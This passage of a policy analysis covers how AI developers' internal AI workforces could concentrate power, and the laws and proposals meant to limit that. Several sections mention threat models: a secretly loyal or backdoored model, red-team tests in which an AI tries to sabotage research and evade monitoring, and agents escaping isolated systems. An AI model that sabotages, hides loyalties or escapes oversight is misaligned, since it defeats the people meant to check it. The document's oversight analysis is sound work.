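| Building a hidden loyalty into new models | Thousands | Weak outside checks, and customers in government |
| Outmatching every human team in a field such as hacking or weapons design | Hundreds of thousands to tens of millions | Expert ability that rivals lack |
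| Running the US government and armed forces | 3 to 4 million | Robots, and the authority to replace people |
| Ending most workers' bargaining power in the United States | Over 100 million | AI and robots that can do nearly every job |
| Outgrowing the rest of the world | Probably billions | More than half of world output, and technology that doesn't spread |

These numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates, and the one for hacking or weapons design depends heavily on the field. Matching the whole human labour force is a reasonable threshold only for the last use. Even then, if 3.6 billion AI workers could do only office work, builders, nurses and farmers would still have plenty of bargaining power.

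No number of AI workers is enough by itself to give a developer this kind of power. OpenAI may have had several million AI workers in 2025, and it gained nothing like the power these arguments describe. Hadshar says that if AI stopped improving now, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentrations of power. A developer's power also depends on how many AI workers its rivals have. A developer with 20 million expert AI workers would have only a modest advantage over a rival with 15 million, but one with 2 million could have an overwhelming advantage if nobody else had any.

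A developer's AI workforce is also likely to pass the lower thresholds years before it matches the human labour force in size. If OpenAI's AI workforce grew by a factor of 2.5 to 6.25 a year, it would pass 20 million within 7 to 14 months of October 2025 and 3.6 billion between 2029 and 2032. If AI became better than the best human experts at hacking or weapons research in 2027, a leading developer would probably already have enough chips to run millions of these AI experts.

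## Laws and proposals to limit or share that power

A regulator worried about one developer's AI workforce would need to know how many chips the developer has, what share of them run its own agents, how many agents it runs, what they are working on and who assigns their tasks. No developer publishes all of this.

The most detailed list of things to report is in Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, an earlier paper by the lead author of the article on an intelligence explosion. It proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research. They were not designed to measure the size of a workforce, but several come close:

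| What outsiders need to know | Closest proposed metric | What developers have published |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Total computing used | OpenAI's power use, while outsiders estimate the rest |
| Share running internal agents | How computing is divided between activities | Partial figures, such as OpenAI's spending per researcher |
| Number of agents | None | OpenAI's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays |
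| Their tasks | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Anthropic's total for work done with little supervision, and OpenAI's success rates on some tasks |
| Who directs them | Lists of what agents may do without human approval | Very little |

The second row matters most. Developers almost certainly have these figures, because they plan and pay for computing in detail, but rivals could learn a lot from them. Many frontier developers stopped disclosing even their training compute in 2024. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect such data confidentially, perhaps as industry totals. Industry totals would help track automation, but they would hide a single developer's lead. If five developers started with equal numbers of agents and the total doubled, all five might have doubled, or one might have grown sixfold while the others did not grow.

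The share of research spending that goes on computing is an easier metric to collect. If a developer spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and other research costs, the share is 80 per cent. It should rise as AI takes over work from people. But it would also rise, to 90 per cent, if the developer spent another $10 billion on a bigger training run and automated nothing.

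Most of these metrics show automation only after it has happened. If a developer had automated all but one research task, and that task held up the rest, automating it might speed up progress enormously while hardly changing the metrics. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves and could understate automation if they feared government intervention.

Even good figures don't determine when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the 14 metrics have no clear level above which automation is excessive, and that Anthropic has not proposed levels at which the figures it reports would trigger limits. Developers' own safety policies do contain thresholds. As of March 2026, Anthropic's threshold was compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast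 as before. That estimate uses a later baseline, so it isn't directly comparable with the threshold, but the threshold no longer looks remote. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement is a model as useful to each researcher as a very good mid-career engineer. This threshold is based on the quality of the AI workers and doesn't address how many the company may run.

### What present rules require on internal use

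California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has become the pattern for other American states. Under the law, a developer "deploys" a model only when it gives a third party access, but large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

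The public doesn't see these summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law, according to Plural Policy's digest of the bill. Lawmakers also removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to a California Legislature analysis. They cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every 11 minutes at its May 2026 rate of sales.

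New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The frameworks it requires are identical to California's, and reports of serious incidents must state whether they involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers must report these incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and register with the state every two years. New York has no whistleblower protections for developers' staff.

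Of the three laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit, starting in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Staff can report concerns anonymously inside the company or use a state hotline. The audits may come late, because OpenAI could have tens or hundreds of millions of AI workers by then if the trends described earlier continue.

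Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found three gaps in the rules of 2025, the first of which is scope. California and New York require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Running thousands of agents on research every day would surely count, but it is much less clear whether 50 engineers trying a new model for a month would. The text of SB 315 published by the Illinois General Assembly uses the same word. New York may be able to fill the gap without a new law, because its Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the existing one (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

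The second gap is that internal systems change continuously. A developer might assess a model in January, then train it on the company's code and connect it to new tools in February. By March the model could be far more capable, even though no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under criteria the developer itself wrote.

The third gap is that regulators lack a way to find out about models that developers use only internally. When a company releases a model, users, researchers and rivals soon learn what it can do. Outsiders can't test an internal model this way, and the state summaries don't have to include the underlying test results. Regulators can't ask for details of a system they don't know about, and New York's register will list the developers but not the systems they run internally.

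In the European Union, the AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and Kwon and Casper think this probably includes most internal agents. The exemption for scientific research is narrow and shouldn't extend to building commercial models. But they conclude that European regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of the developer's safety procedures for internal systems, because the code of practice requires detailed reports only when a developer places a model on the market. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their first, because one of the act's recitals suggests that building a model into a system for internal use counts as placing it on the market. The detailed reports would then be due, though this reading hasn't been tested.

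The federal government has relied on voluntary promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed to put controls on their models, and to have an internal team check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The one-page accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves. None of the four measures concerns how many agents a company runs or who directs them.

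The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further. It combines independent audits with a single national standard (Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*). Licensed outside bodies would assess the largest developers. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's own use of its models, but requires a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). A developer could use its AI workers to dominate several industries, or to help a president ignore the courts, without reaching either threshold.

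### Training thresholds and the size of a workforce

Most of these rules use training compute to decide which models to cover. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Regulators chose this measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable.

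California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is based on the computing used to train a model, which has almost nothing to do with how many copies the developer runs. In 2025, OpenAI's inference chips could do about 10²⁵ usable operations a day, which adds up to the threshold amount every ten days. A developer that trains a model just over the threshold has the same legal status whether it runs 1,000 AI workers or a billion. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs millions of copies may not have trained anything.

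Efficiency gains widen the gap in two ways. If inference efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, the same chips can run about 16 times as many AI workers of the same quality after three years, without a new training run above any threshold. Training also gets more efficient, and at the 2.7-fold yearly gain that Tadepalli cites for language models, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 5 × 10²⁴ in three years, below both thresholds.

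Kwon and Casper mention limits on cumulative inference compute as one alternative. For an AI workforce, a regulator would want to count only the computing used by agents whose tasks come from the developer's own staff. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI implies about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per AI worker per day. Stricter duties could therefore begin at 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day, which was enough for a million AI workers in 2025.

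That threshold would soon correspond to a larger workforce. After three years, the same amount of computing would support 3.4 million workers if efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, and more than 400 million if it improved 7.5-fold, the two ends of Tadepalli's range. The regulator would have to lower the threshold regularly, using efficiency data that only developers have. Counting operations would also miss many agents on long tasks, because they can fill a chip's memory while using about 3 per cent of its rated speed. Chip-hours would be a better unit, since they include the time a chip is full of waiting agents.

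| Measure | What it misses | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of copies, and companies that only run models | Chips and length of the training run |
| Total chips held | Whether customers or the developer use them | Sales, rental contracts and electricity |
| Chip-hours used by internal agents | Efficiency gains | Scheduling records, checked against total chips |
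| Agent-hours | How much work agents do in an hour | Logs that the developer keeps |
| Work completed | Little, if the measurement is good | Experts grading a sample of real tasks |

The measures further down the table come closer to what matters, but they are harder to check. A sensible system would probably use total chips to decide which companies to examine, then chip-hours and samples of work to decide what rules those companies must follow. Total chips would also identify a company that runs a large AI workforce on somebody else's model.

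### Evaluators inside companies

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test a model before a developer uses it internally, or place evaluators inside certain companies to audit or supervise research. US nuclear regulators already keep resident inspectors at power stations, and bank supervisors examine banks in a similar way. Such evaluators could see internal models that outsiders cannot detect, and could notice changes without waiting for the next report.

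METR's review of Anthropic gave it information that no outsider could have estimated, but the public saw little of the best evidence. An evaluator that needs the company's invitation can lose access if it is too critical. An evaluator with a legal right to access is harder to remove, though it may come to share the company's outlook. Giving more people access to secret methods also makes leaks more likely.

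Evaluators could also test the developer's defences. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert backdoors in a copy of the company's research environment, then counting how many attempts the usual monitoring catches. A high catch rate would offer more reassurance about agents that misbehave than about a chief executive who can order staff to switch the monitoring off.

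### Limits on the pace of automated research

A government could limit how much a developer's models may improve in a given period, or allow research to continue only if safety measures are adequate. Chan and colleagues list both as options. Eli Lifland and co-authors propose a mandatory delay before a developer may use a new model for AI research, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

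Suppose the returns to research effort are exactly 1, progress is proportional to the number of AI researchers, and software efficiency would double every 4.5 months without a delay. With a six-month delay, the developer always runs its research on six-month-old software. Once growth is steady, it has about 58 per cent as many researchers as its chips could otherwise support, and software efficiency doubles every 7.7 months. The delay has a much greater effect if progress is accelerating. In the 17-month example of an intelligence explosion, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, which would be impossible if the researchers were always six months out of date.

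A rule that delays new models would have to define what counts as one. A developer that improves its agents a little every day may never have a new model under that definition. Better scheduling or caching would also enlarge the workforce without changing the model. A developer that observed the delay would lose its lead if rivals, especially foreign ones, ignored it, so most advocates want ways to verify that others are complying.

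### Oversight of data centres

Chips are easier to find than software, so data centres are a natural place to enforce limits. Chan and colleagues propose closer oversight of data centres that do automated research, with procedures that let operators and developers pause particular research workloads in an emergency. They also suggest isolating some research systems from outside networks so that neither the agents nor the model can get out.

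Operators can easily report how many chips a customer rents and how much electricity those chips use. It is much harder for them to tell research agents from agents that work for paying customers, because both run the same model on the same kind of chip. To distinguish them, an operator would need the developer's scheduling records, which developers regard as secret. Oversight through operators also works less well when a developer runs its own sites, as Google does, because the company would be reporting on itself.

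### Wider access to strong models

If the danger comes from one group having much better AI than everyone else, one response is to give more people access. Chan and colleagues want citizens and civil society to have timely access to systems good enough to detect, document and challenge unlawful uses of AI. At $1 to $10 for an hour's work, a watchdog with $1 million a year could afford the equivalent of 50 to 500 full-time investigators, a number few such groups have now.

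Access would not make them equal to a developer with 20 million AI workers, because they would still have far fewer chips. Public grants of computing time would narrow that gap, but they would cost money. The usual objection to wide access is misuse, since a model that helps a journalist find weaknesses in a government's software can also help a criminal. Early access for selected courts, legislatures, universities and newspapers would reduce that risk, but somebody would have to choose which ones receive it.

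### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In the 2025 article *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars argue for designing AI agents that obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. Chan and colleagues list a legal requirement of this kind among ways to limit governments' use of AI. It would restore part of the check that officials and soldiers now provide when they refuse an order. If the same rule applied to every copy of an AI, a leader couldn't keep looking for one that would obey, as Nixon did with his officials.

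A rule that AI agents must refuse illegal orders works best when the law is clear. An agent told to delete evidence that a court has demanded should refuse. But an agent told to buy up a rival, lobby for a tax change or spend a billion hours on weapons research may have no legal reason to refuse, so the rule does little to limit power gained lawfully. It could also strengthen a government that writes oppressive laws. And a developer could build a model that passes every test of lawfulness but is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, so the rule depends on inspecting how the model was trained.

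### Separation of duties

An AI developer could put different people in charge of setting research agents' tasks, changing how the next model is trained, altering the monitoring and approving the use of more chips. A chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would then need help from several people, any of whom could refuse or report the request. Banks usually apply the same principle by not letting one person both make trades and keep the records of them. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, who did both jobs in Singapore, hid losses of more than £800 million.

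The accord of September 2026 creates a mild separation of powers by keeping the team that checks the controls, and the board committee that receives its reports, apart from the people who run research. The lists of what agents may do without human approval could extend this separation to AI workers, for example by requiring two people to sign off before an agent changes the training data. But formal lists may not match what happens, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn, because a busy manager can approve everything without reading it. The separation is also weaker if one executive can dismiss all the people involved, or if AI takes over their jobs and answers to the same person.

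### Competition law

In July 2024, the competition authorities of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union jointly warned that control of scarce inputs such as specialised chips could let a few companies dominate AI. These authorities can block mergers, forbid exclusive contracts and sometimes require a dominant company to supply its rivals. Their most useful targets for limiting AI workforces are probably deals that reserve chips for one company, such as Anthropic's contract for the whole of SpaceX's older Memphis site.

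Being large is not illegal in itself, so competition law does little to limit a developer that gets ahead through better research. Enforcement is also slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, won a ruling in August 2024 and got an order on remedies in September 2025. An AI workforce growing 6.25-fold a year would multiply about 8,000-fold in the nearly five years from lawsuit to remedies. Competition law can also conflict with other safeguards, because rivals that agree to slow down together may be accused of running a cartel.

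### Public ownership and profit sharing

Sam Altman proposed in 2021 that large American companies pay a yearly tax, in shares, of 2.5 per cent of their value, which a fund would distribute to citizens. The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would have developers promise to give away part of any profits that reached a substantial fraction of world output.

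Both share money but do almost nothing to change who has control. The payments may also be small. If leading developers made a 20 per cent profit on their $135 billion of yearly revenue and gave it all away, each American would receive about $80. With $1 trillion of revenue and the same profit margin, each would receive about $590.

Public ownership would change who directs the AI workforce. A government could buy a controlling stake in a developer, or build its own data centres and let universities, hospitals and local authorities set the agents' tasks. Public ownership would spread control more widely only if the government shared it with others. A state that owned the leading developer outright would control the AI workforce as well as the army, the police and taxation.

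### How rules can concentrate power themselves

Nearly every proposal gives someone new authority that could be abused. An official who can pause a data centre in an emergency can also threaten to pause it unless the developer builds what the president wants. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. This risk of abuse is a serious objection, because a head of state could misuse AI even if no developer were far ahead.

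Rules can protect a leading company even when nobody intends it. An audit that costs $20 million is trivial for a developer with $50 billion of sales but ruinous for one with $50 million, which is a good reason to apply the strictest duties only to the largest developers. Limits on growth can also protect a leader. Suppose the leader has 20 million AI workers and a newcomer has 1 million. If no workforce may more than double each year, the newcomer needs more than four years to reach the leader's present size, and the leader can stay 20 times as large throughout. If every developer is instead capped at 20 million workers, a newcomer growing 6.25-fold a year catches up in about 20 months. A cap on size therefore shares power better than a cap on growth, but it would be harder to enforce because any count of AI workers is uncertain.

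A single national standard would spare developers from following several sets of state rules, but if it replaced the state laws, one federal administration could weaken all the requirements at once. With separate regulators in California, New York and Illinois, a company with the president's support would still have to answer to the state regulators.

Several familiar safeguards would make abuse harder. Legislators can write the same numerical limits for every company into law, which would leave officials less discretion. One agency can collect the data while another decides whether to act, and a court can review any pause order within days. Emergency powers can expire unless the legislature renews them. None of these safeguards would stop a government willing to ignore its own courts.

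Chan and colleagues also propose limits on the government's own AI. They suggest publishing the instructions that official systems follow, and buying AI tools that help the branches of government check each other. A legislature that relied on the executive's data centres could lose its AI workers during a dispute, so it would need its own contracts, preferably with a different developer from the one that supplies the president.
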